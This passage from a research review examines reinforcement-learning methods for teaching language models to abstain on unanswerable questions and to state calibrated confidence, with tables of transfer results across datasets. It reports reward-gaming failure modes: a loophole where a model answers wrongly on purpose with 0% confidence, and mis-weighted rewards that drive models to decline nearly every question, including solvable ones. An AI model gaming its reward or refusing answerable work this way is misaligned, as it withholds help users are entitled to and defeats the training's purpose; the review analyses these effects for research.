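where λ and R_max set the scale. The term for each sentence is highest when c equals f. If the checker gives a sentence 0.2, a confidence of 0.9 contributes −1.86 and a confidence of 0.2 contributes −0.50. Another version uses DPO on pairs of answers with identical sentences, one with the checker's scores and the other with random ones, so the model can only learn from the scores.

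Zhang and colleagues trained on WildHallu, a dataset of entities that people had asked chatbots about, and tested on biographies and PopQA. They measured how well the order of the confidence scores matched the order of the checker's scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On biographies, untrained Llama 3 8B scored 0.01, the DPO version scored 0.67, and LUQ, a method that compares many sampled answers, scored 0.64. On PopQA, the DPO version and LUQ both scored 0.63. The DPO version's calibration error was 0.06 on biographies and 0.04 on PopQA, compared with about 0.24 for the untrained model on both. As with LoGU, the skill carried over to new datasets of long answers.

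Rewards for accurate confidence and accurate facts can conflict. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found that a model rewarded for both at once tends to give every claim high confidence as its facts improve. They therefore trained confidence first, using pairs of answers that made the same claims, with the confidence scores corrected in one of them. They then rewarded factual accuracy without letting that reward affect the parts of the answer that express confidence. Each claim earned 0.4 if true and lost 0.6 if false, so stating a claim raised the expected reward only if it had more than a 60% chance of being true.

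A model's long answers can become much more accurate without the model getting better at judging which of its claims are true. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% for the base model to 65.9%, but the scores became no better at separating true claims from false ones (AUROC 0.68 against 0.69), and calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.12 to 0.19. On two other sets of long questions, AUROC did improve, from 0.54 to 0.67 and from 0.59 to 0.67.

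Zhang and colleagues tested transfer from long answers to short ones by giving TriviaQA questions to their LoVeC Llama models, which they had trained on about 5,600 WildHallu examples. They compared these models with the untrained model and with one that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on 174,000 TriviaQA questions.

| Source of confidence on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
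| Untrained, stated score | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Untrained, probability of "true" | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Untrained, agreement between samples | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| LoVeC, supervised training only | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Model trained on TriviaQA itself | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Supervised training alone gave the lowest ECE in the table, but the model could barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The reinforcement learning and DPO versions did carry over, raising AUROC from chance to about 0.70 with no short questions or trivia in their training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LoVeC comes close to the model trained on TriviaQA, but LoVeC's 0.71 is well below that model's 0.86, and sampling several answers from the untrained model gave 0.73. Long-form training taught the model to state in one pass roughly what its samples would have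 shown, which supports *UNCLE*'s finding that long-form training helps short answers. LoVeC had no version trained on short answers, so it can't test the other half of the asymmetry.

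## Unanswerable maths problems and questions about time: abstention learned by reinforcement learning

Trivia questions and biographies test what a model remembers, but some questions have no answer because of how they are written. A maths problem may omit a number it needs, or a question may ask who someone's husband was in a year when she was single. Three groups have used reinforcement learning to teach models to decline such questions, then tested them on other kinds of question. Two of the groups trained mainly on maths problems and report that abstention carried over to factual questions. The third trained on questions about dates and found that abstention was hard to transfer to other datasets. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests, some of which a model could pass by declining everything.

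### Ordinary reinforcement learning makes models abstain less

Developers usually use a verifiable reward to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A program compares the final answer with the answer key and gives a point if they match. "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer, so a model gets a higher average score by guessing than by abstaining, as it does on most benchmarks.

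*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some of the questions have no known answer, contain a false premise, ask for an opinion or concern events after the model's training data end. Others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kg, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The models did fairly well on questions with no known answer and poorly on the rest. Model size made almost no difference on average, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

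Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less on average, and did worse even on maths and science. In Tülu 3, an open model with a published copy from each stage of training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased correct abstention, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced it. On questions with missing context, though, supervised fine-tuning had already caused a sharp drop.

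Longer reasoning didn't improve abstention. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit of one model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its correct abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete maths problems and fell on another. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt describing when to abstain also raised abstention, with little loss of precision. Training may therefore only need to bring out an ability that the models partly have.

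### Maths problems with something missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the same damage in four small open models and tried to prevent it. (This is not the Shi of *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*.) Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths cut the share of unanswerable word problems that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined from 30% to 8%. Their remedy was to mix unanswerable problems into the training. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by editing competition problems in one of five ways:

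- It deletes a key fact. In one problem, a blackboard shows consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. If the problem doesn't give the starting number, the list could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased.
- It makes a key fact vague. The set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015} becomes "the set of some positive integers".
- It adds an impossible condition, such as a polynomial that has to equal both 1 and 0 at the same point.
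- It asks about something the problem never mentions. A question about the angle between a clock's hands at 2:15 becomes "What is the previous angle?"
- It removes the question and leaves only the facts.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model given the edited blackboard problem assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training with edited problems, it worked out that many lists of numbers would fit and replied "I don't know".

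Two of the researchers checked 300 edits and judged 87% of o3-mini's correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Some of the problems in o3-mini's remaining 13% may still be solvable, in which case the training rewarded abstention when it should have rewarded an answer.

Shi and colleagues replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of about 40,000 training problems with edited ones, and told the model in every question to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. The reward was 1 for solving a solvable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an edited one, and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and would solve it with probability p if it is answerable. Abstaining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p, so abstaining pays when

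$$q>\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

At p = 0.5, the model should abstain if the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds one in three. But on a solvable problem, abstaining earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. The reward therefore trains the model to spot faults in the question, and doesn't encourage it to abstain when a solvable problem is too hard for it.

The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning to training in which 10% of the problems were edited. UMWP is a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people. SelfAware contains unanswerable general questions, such as where all aliens are located.

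| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited problems, declined | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| UMWP, declined | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| SelfAware, declined | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| GSM8K, right | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| AMC 2023 competition, right | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

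Within maths, the three larger models did learn to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5 7B declined 81% of the UMWP problems but at most 12% of the GSM8K problems, since it still solved 88% of those. Because UMWP doesn't come from o3-mini, the model must have learned more than to recognise traces of o3-mini's editing.

The transfer to factual questions is less convincing, although Shi and colleagues present it as evidence that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge. They used only the unanswerable part of SelfAware, so, as in R-Tuning's test, blanket refusal would have scored 100%. Questions with no known answer are also the kind that Kirichenko and colleagues found easiest for ordinary models. In addition, ordinary reinforcement learning had already damaged the starting model's abstention. In a separate experiment with a different prompt, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct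 declined 71% of the same SelfAware questions without extra training, so much of the rise from 9% to 99% may be a return to earlier behaviour. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required box, so it missed doubts expressed in other words.

Editing a larger share of the problems increased abstention and usually lowered accuracy. For Qwen2.5 7B, average abstention on the three unanswerable sets was below 20% when 1% of the problems were edited, about 80% when a tenth were edited, and 95% when a third or a half were edited. Its average accuracy on answerable maths fell from about 55% with no edited problems to 45% when half were edited. The 1.5-billion-parameter maths model abstained little until 30% of the problems were edited.

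### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't help a user fix the question, so Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also rewarded a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for explaining why a problem can't be answered. One of their problems gives the equation cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. On this problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a further 0.7 if a small checking model confirms that the explanation identifies the missing definition. On answerable problems, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. Responses in the required format earn an extra point on both kinds of problem.

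The penalty of −1 makes abstaining much riskier than under Shi and colleagues' reward, because abstaining on a solvable problem now scores lower than a wrong answer. If the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem when it is answerable, abstaining has the higher expected reward only if the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 60%, or 83% assuming the model's explanation fails.

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked responses by DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, to questions from 12 of the AbstentionBench datasets. These 12 datasets covered medicine, ethics, biology and reading comprehension as well as maths. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on the edited competition problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

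On a test built mostly from the datasets used in the supervised stage, the model went from declining 9% of unanswerable questions to declining 68%. It also declined 20% of answerable questions, up from 19%. This isn't a test of transfer, because the supervised stage used other questions from the same datasets. An ablation comes closer. A version trained only on maths, without the supervised stage, declined 65% of unanswerable questions and 12.5% of answerable ones across eight subjects. It chose when to decline slightly better than the full model, though it could rarely explain why. Maths is one of the eight subjects, so these figures probably overstate how well it did on the others.

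Abstain-QA is a cleaner test because its multiple-choice questions appeared in neither stage. It combines questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of South India, with questions from MMLU and PopQA. Liang and colleagues removed "I don't know" from the answer options, so to abstain the model had to write that phrase in a box, as in training. The AUROC in the table measures how well the model's decision to answer separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

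| Test questions | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | AUROC of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% | 0.52 → 0.53 |
| MMLU | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| PopQA | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% | 0.64 → 0.74 |

On the Carnatic music questions, the model declined more of both the answerable and the unanswerable ones, and its ability to separate them stayed close to chance, although Liang and colleagues read the result as a sign that abstention carries over to unfamiliar domains. On MMLU, almost nothing changed. PopQA shows a real gain, since abstention rose 25 points on the unanswerable questions and only 3 points on the others. On SelfAware, abstention rose from 82% to 91%, but again there were no answerable questions for comparison.

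Training with unanswerable questions also lowered accuracy on answerable ones, compared with training without them. In the main test, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% in the original model to 57%, but a version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5%. Five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%, which fits the view that part of the ability was there before training. In the *Minecraft* test of Thakur and colleagues, Abstain-R1 mostly became more cautious, which also suggests that the gains outside its training data are modest.

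### Questions about dates

Asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, her husband from 1968 to 1974. She had divorced in 1965, so the right response is that there is no answer. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on TimeQA, a set of such questions with a long passage to consult. Its Easy version mostly uses explicit dates, and its Hard version uses vaguer ones such as "early 1980s".

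They first fine-tuned the models on reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$R_{\text{ans}}=\begin{cases}1.0 & \text{if the model correctly says "No Answer"}\\ \text{ROUGE-L}+\text{EM} & \text{if it answers an answerable question}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

ROUGE-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the right answer, from 0 to 1, and EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. An exactly right answer therefore scores 2.0, twice as much as a correct abstention. A correct format adds 0.5. Reinforcement learning failed without the supervised stage.

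The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the exact answer to 43% of the Easy test questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. It declined to answer 38% of the unanswerable questions and 9% of the answerable ones, so it could partly tell them apart. On the Hard version, reinforcement learning made it avoid abstaining.

To test transfer, Zhou and colleagues used MMLU, HellaSwag and SQuAD v2. In the first two, they deleted the right option from 12% of the questions and a wrong option from the rest, so every question had three choices. SQuAD v2 has questions about passages, and about half of the 3,000 sampled questions could not be answered from their passage. The next table shows rates calculated from their counts for models trained on TimeQA-Easy. Each cell gives the percentage of unanswerable questions declined, the percentage of answerable questions declined, and the AUROC of the decision whether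 to decline.

| Version | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 15 / 15 / 0.50 | 8 / 6 / 0.51 | 83 / 71 / 0.56 |
| 1.5B, supervised training | 18 / 9 / 0.54 | 12 / 8 / 0.52 | 69 / 45 / 0.62 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 2 / 0 / 0.51 | 3 / 0 / 0.52 | 1 / 0 / 0.50 |
| 7B, untrained | 3 / 3 / 0.50 | 7 / 3 / 0.52 | 13 / 1 / 0.56 |
| 7B, supervised training | 14 / 8 / 0.53 | 17 / 5 / 0.56 | 69 / 22 / 0.73 |

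(The supervised versions in the table trained on questions, passages and answers, without o1's reasoning.)

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to carry over to other domains. This is clearly true of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which declined to answer only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, while the untrained model declined 1,266. For example, one passage mentions that the Bowl of Hygieia is a common pharmacy symbol in the Netherlands. When asked which country no longer uses it, the trained model answered "Netherlands".

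But the supervised 7-billion-parameter model did improve on SQuAD, where its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73, a larger gain than Abstain-R1 made on PopQA. SQuAD, like TimeQA, asks the model to find an answer in a passage. The multiple-choice sets don't, and no version scored far above chance on them.

Zhou and colleagues also trained on one version of TimeQA, Easy or Hard, and tested on the other. After reinforcement learning on Easy, the small model gave the exact answer to 29.8% of Hard questions, better than the 26.7% it reached after training on Hard itself. After training on Hard, it gave the exact answer to 27.9% of Easy questions, compared with 42.7% after training on Easy. They suggest that such a small model rarely succeeds on Hard questions, so it gets too little reward to learn from.

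These percentages count right answers as well as right abstentions, so they don't show that abstention itself transferred. They also seem to come from a reward that used only ROUGE-L, since the matched scores are identical to those for that reward elsewhere in the paper. When the reward also included exact match, training on Hard reached 35.8% on Hard, so the advantage of training on Easy may depend on the weaker reward. Supervised training showed the opposite asymmetry, scoring 4.0% on Easy after training on Hard and 1.8% after training on Easy, but differences between scores this low mean little.

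### Why maths seemed to carry over and dates didn't

**Missing information and missing knowledge.** A model can notice that a maths problem lacks a number just by trying to solve it. To notice that the right option is missing from an MMLU question, it usually has to know the right answer. This would explain why MMLU results barely changed in either Liang and colleagues' or Zhou and colleagues' experiment, although one trained mainly on maths and the other on dates. PopQA fits this explanation less well, because it asks for facts and Abstain-R1 improved on it. None of these three experiments directly tests Kamath and colleagues' finding that spotting unanswerable questions and predicting one's own errors are separate skills. Shi and colleagues could have tested it with Olympiad problems, of which Qwen2.5 7B solved only 23% after the mixed training. But they scored only accuracy on these problems,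 so it isn't clear how often the model said it couldn't solve an answerable one.

The evidence on model size is partial. In Zhou and colleagues' supervised experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model transferred better to SQuAD than the smaller one. But they used reinforcement learning, the method that failed most clearly, only on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was also the only one specialised in maths. It did learn to abstain once the share of edited problems reached 30%, so small size alone doesn't rule out learning the behaviour.

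**Balance of rewards and data.** Researchers have tested this balance most thoroughly, though mainly on the kind of question used in training. Only 12.4% of the TimeQA-Easy training questions are unanswerable. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model declined every test question, including all 2,544 answerable ones. If s is the share of unanswerable questions and v is the average reward for attempting an answerable one, declining everything gives an average reward of s and answering everything gives (1 − s)v. At 12.4%, answering everything gives the higher reward when v exceeds 0.14. At 50%, v has to exceed 1, which is unlikely for a model still in training.

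That arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues also trained with 50% unanswerable problems, and their reward favoured declining everything even more strongly, since a right answer earned at most 1 instead of 2. Yet even their 1.5-billion-parameter model got 43% of answerable problems right, down from about 49%, while declining about 95% of unanswerable ones. A faulty maths problem may be easier to recognise than a gap in a long passage, which would make it easier for the model to learn to decline selectively. This is a guess, because the two groups also used different training algorithms.

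Other experiments confirm that abstention is highly sensitive to the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents, models that look up information before answering, and found that a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining produced 99.9% abstention when reinforcement learning started from scratch. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), an abstention reward of 0.3 on medical multiple-choice questions made a 2-billion-parameter Granite model decline every question, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 41%. The same method failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to have an effect. *TIAR* (2026) uses the model's own sampled responses to adjust the reward during training.

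Changing the balance of rewards mostly changes how often a model abstains. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, their model declined more unanswerable questions (82%, up from 68%) but also more answerable ones (36%, up from 20%). Its ability to tell the two apart barely changed, with an AUROC of 0.73 without the penalty and 0.74 with it.

**Shared surface features.** The same instruction to say "I don't know" appeared throughout Shi and colleagues' training, and SelfAware responses counted only if they used that phrase in the same box. The model may have carried over a response to the instruction as much as a judgement about the question. Zhou and colleagues' only clear success was on SQuAD, the test set whose format was closest to the training data. The UMWP results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the model recognises unanswerable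 problems by traces of o3-mini's editing. However, none of the three groups varied the instruction or the format while keeping the questions the same.

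## Rewarding calibrated confidence, and testing it on other datasets

In the maths and date experiments, a model got the same reward for "I don't know" whether it was nearly sure that the question had no answer or only slightly suspicious. Other methods have the model state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and the reward depends on how well the percentage fits the outcome. Several groups have tested models trained this way on datasets not used in training. On those datasets, the models became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but their percentages stayed much too high.

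### Why an honest percentage earns the most

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence c. If the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, −(c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns on average

$$-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=-(c-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the term before it is highest, at zero, when c = p, so the best policy is to state the true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

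This reward has a loophole. An honest model earns −p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certainly right, but also when it is certainly wrong. A model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a point for a right answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

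$$R=z-(c-z)^2.$$

A right answer now earns 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², where c is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². This is still highest when c = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability of being right.

Suppose a model could date a treaty to 1648, with a 70% chance of being right, or to 1659, with a 20% chance.

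| Response | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648, stated at 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1648, stated at 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| 1648, stated at 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1659, stated at 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wrong on purpose, stated at 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

In this derivation, the chance p is the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart, so the reward doesn't remove the firm errors that Yax and colleagues found. The derivation also covers only the questions the model trains on, so it doesn't predict what percentage the model will state on other kinds of questions.

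### Rewards that pay for giving up

Small changes to the formula reopen the loophole. If the calibration term has weight k, an honest model's average reward is p − kp(1 − p), which is negative when p is less than 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, a model gets more reward by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one, at weight 1, puts that threshold at about 65%.

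*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models exploit this in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct after training with five rewards. The researchers made the HotpotQA questions harder by removing two of the supplied passages at random.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy / medium / hard | Competition-style maths, easy |
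|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% / 43% / 21% | 53% |
| Brier score alone | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% / 6% / 2% | 0% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53% / 23% / 10% | 0% |
| Correctness plus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63% / 42% / 20% | 51% |

With the double-weighted Brier score, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on the hardest HotpotQA questions. Late in training, models given such rewards sometimes abstained by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A weight of 2 sets the same 50% threshold for abstaining as a penalty of one point per error. But the model did not keep to this threshold on the maths set, where it abstained on nearly every problem, including problems that the same model solved half the time when trained only for correctness.

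Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly erred in the intended direction. Underconfidence might help on unfamiliar questions, where models are usually overconfident. Their main experiments can't show whether it does, because they tested each model on the kind of question it had trained on.

Even a reward without the loophole may reduce accuracy somewhat during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that when a model is overconfident, the change that most improves its accuracy conflicts with the change that most improves its calibration. This is compatible with the derivation, which describes the best final policy, not how training reaches it. In their experiments with Qwen3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning solved 40.0% of the problems in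 a 2024 maths competition and RLCR solved 32.8%. The gap was smaller when averaged over five maths benchmarks. RLCR solved 56.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning solved 57.4%, or 60.4% if the model didn't have to state its confidence. Their method, DCPO, averaged 60.8%. It scores the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that each reward affects only its own part of the response.

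### RLCR: from incomplete documents to trivia, science and maths

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B, which had no chat training, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the needed facts. The researchers supplied eight, including both needed paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. Some questions were therefore easy and others nearly hopeless, so the model had to give both high and low confidence percentages to get a good reward. In each response, it reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence.

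They tested the model on six datasets it had not trained on: TriviaQA and SimpleQA for facts, MATH-500 and GSM8K for maths, CommonsenseQA for common sense, and GPQA for graduate-level science. The table gives averages over the six.

| Version | HotpotQA: AUROC / ECE | Unseen datasets: accuracy | Unseen datasets: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning for correctness only | 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.46 |
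| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 / 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 / 0.21 |

The model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones carried over almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.68 on the unseen datasets against 0.69 on HotpotQA. Calibration got much worse, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.03 to 0.21. That is still half the untrained model's error, but a user who relied on the model's stated confidence would be badly misled on some datasets.

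The classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B, which the researchers trained with supervision to judge the first model's answers. On HotpotQA it was nearly as good as RLCR. On the unseen datasets it lost most of its advantage over the untrained model, as the probes of Kapoor and colleagues did when the question format changed. Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR carried over better: the model reasons about its doubts in words, it had to keep adjusting its percentages as its answers improved during training, and the same model both answers and judges.

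They tested only the first of these. When they told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis, its ECE on the unseen datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the correctness-only model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although the RLCR model had practised the analysis throughout training and may have kept some benefit from it even when told to skip it.

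The model's confidences were also still inconsistent on unseen datasets. For competing answers to the same question, they added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on these datasets, though the excess was smaller than for the correctness-only model.

Training on maths carried over less well. Damani and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers and tested it on HotpotQA and four datasets covering facts, common sense and science. AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60 and ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.25. A version first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis did better on both (0.66 and 0.18), but its accuracy on the five datasets fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% before any training. The two experiments used different test sets, so we can't attribute the gap between them to the training subject alone.

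### From maths to obscure facts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at RLCR's reward from a different starting point. They wanted a model that answers only when its chance of being right is at least t, a threshold the user sets according to the risk they will accept.

At first they wrote the threshold into each training question and charged t/(1 − t) points for an error. The trained model paid little attention to the threshold, and it declined questions even when errors cost nothing. They then had the model state its confidence c and applied the threshold afterwards, so that the system answers if c is at least t and abstains otherwise. To train for all thresholds at once, they rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which doesn't change the best choice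 at any threshold. Averaged over all t from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^c 1\,dt+\int_c^1(2t-1)\,dt=c+(c-c^2)=2c-c^2.$$

An error earns −c + (c − c²) = −c². These are RLCR's rewards, so training with the Brier reward amounts to training a model for users whose tolerance of error is spread evenly across all possible levels.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B Instruct only on maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on SimpleQA, whose questions about obscure facts have little in common with the training data. The calibration error in the table is a variant of ECE that smooths over confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins. The "critic" is a second network that predicts the reward during training, and its final prediction can serve as a confidence score.

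| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy / AUROC / calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy / AUROC / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before this training | 29% / 0.72 / 0.63 | 6% / 0.56 / 0.82 |
| Trained with the Brier reward | 40% / 0.90 / 0.18 | 6% / 0.70 / 0.46 |
| Trained for correctness, critic's prediction | 39% / 0.88 / 0.06 | 3% / 0.73 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68% / 0.71 / 0.16 | 44% / 0.84 / 0.10 |

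The rise in AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.56 to 0.70 is good evidence of transfer, because the model had not trained on any factual questions. Its accuracy hardly changed, so it must have become better at ranking the answers it was already giving by how likely they were to be correct.

The model's confidence percentages were inaccurate on SimpleQA. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration error there as on par with that of frontier models including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is true of Gemini, at 0.45, but Grok-4 did better, at 0.31. If the small model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 52%, although it got 94% of the questions wrong. With a threshold of 50%, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, whereas declining every question would have been correct on 94%.

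Good calibration on the training subject also did not predict good calibration elsewhere. The critic had the lowest calibration error on maths, but on SimpleQA its error was much higher than that of the stated percentages, even though its AUROC was slightly better. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a transferable "meta-skill" independent of factual knowledge. Their results support this for the ranking of answers, but the model carried over much of its confidence on maths problems to questions it could almost never answer correctly.

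### Three sets of questions with documents

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence as the average probability that the model gives to the words of its answer, rather than as a stated percentage. The models received five Wikipedia passages with each question and could answer or say "I don't know". With z and c as before, an answer earns 2z − 1 − 0.5(c − z)², so a confident error earns less than a hesitant one.

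The reward for abstaining was fixed in the date experiments, but here it varies by question. The method samples a group of responses to each question during training and uses the right and wrong answers to estimate q, the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. Abstaining then earns 0.5(2q − 1). If one answer in the group is right and four are wrong, q is 0.89 and abstaining earns 0.39. If four are right and one is wrong, abstaining loses 0.39.

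Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, then tested each copy on all three. Their main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so declining every question scores 0.

| Test questions | Untrained, told it may decline | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the test dataset's own training questions |
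|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −9.1 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| HotpotQA | −11.6 | −1.4 | 5.1 |

They read the negative score on HotpotQA as a sign that transfer depends on which datasets are used for training and testing. Transfer does depend on this, but the score is still 10 points better than the untrained model's. Compared with training on the test dataset itself, training on trivia achieved about 80% of the gain on Natural Questions and about 60% on HotpotQA.

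More importantly, the two gains may have different causes. The untrained model got fewer than half of its answers right on both datasets, so declining more questions at random would have moved its score towards 0, but not above it. Greater caution alone could therefore explain the improvement to −1.4 on HotpotQA, but not the score of 9.7 on Natural Questions. More accurate answers are also unlikely to explain the 9.7, since a model trained directly on Natural Questions to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, scored only −1.0.

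The copies trained on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA each scored above 0 on both datasets they hadn't seen. Their scores on each other's training dataset are evidence of better judgement, for the same reason. Their TriviaQA scores mean little, because the untrained model already scored 27.4 there. Kamath and colleagues' error classifier had also transferred poorly to HotpotQA.

### The percentages a model never tries

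*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* argues that rewarding stated confidence can't teach a model to say it is 30% confident if it almost never says so already, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B all start out stating a few high percentages almost regardless of whether they are right, and they state a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses.

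The effect follows from the way these methods update a model. Let π be the probability that the model states a particular percentage, u the average reward for stating it, and J the average reward over everything the model might state. The push towards that percentage is

$$\pi\,(u-J).$$

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and it states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. Stating the honest 30% gives 0.42 more reward on average, but training pushes the model only weakly towards it if the model rarely states it. The push is about 0.004 if the model states 30% in one response out of a hundred, and about 0.11, some 25 times stronger, if it does so half the time. The abstention reward for open-ended medical questions failed because of a similar problem.

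A model in this position can still lower its ECE by moving from one high percentage to a slightly lower one. That doesn't improve its ranking of answers, and it leaves the model unable to adjust its confidence when questions get harder. After RLCR training, Qwen3 8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### A wider range of percentages before the reward

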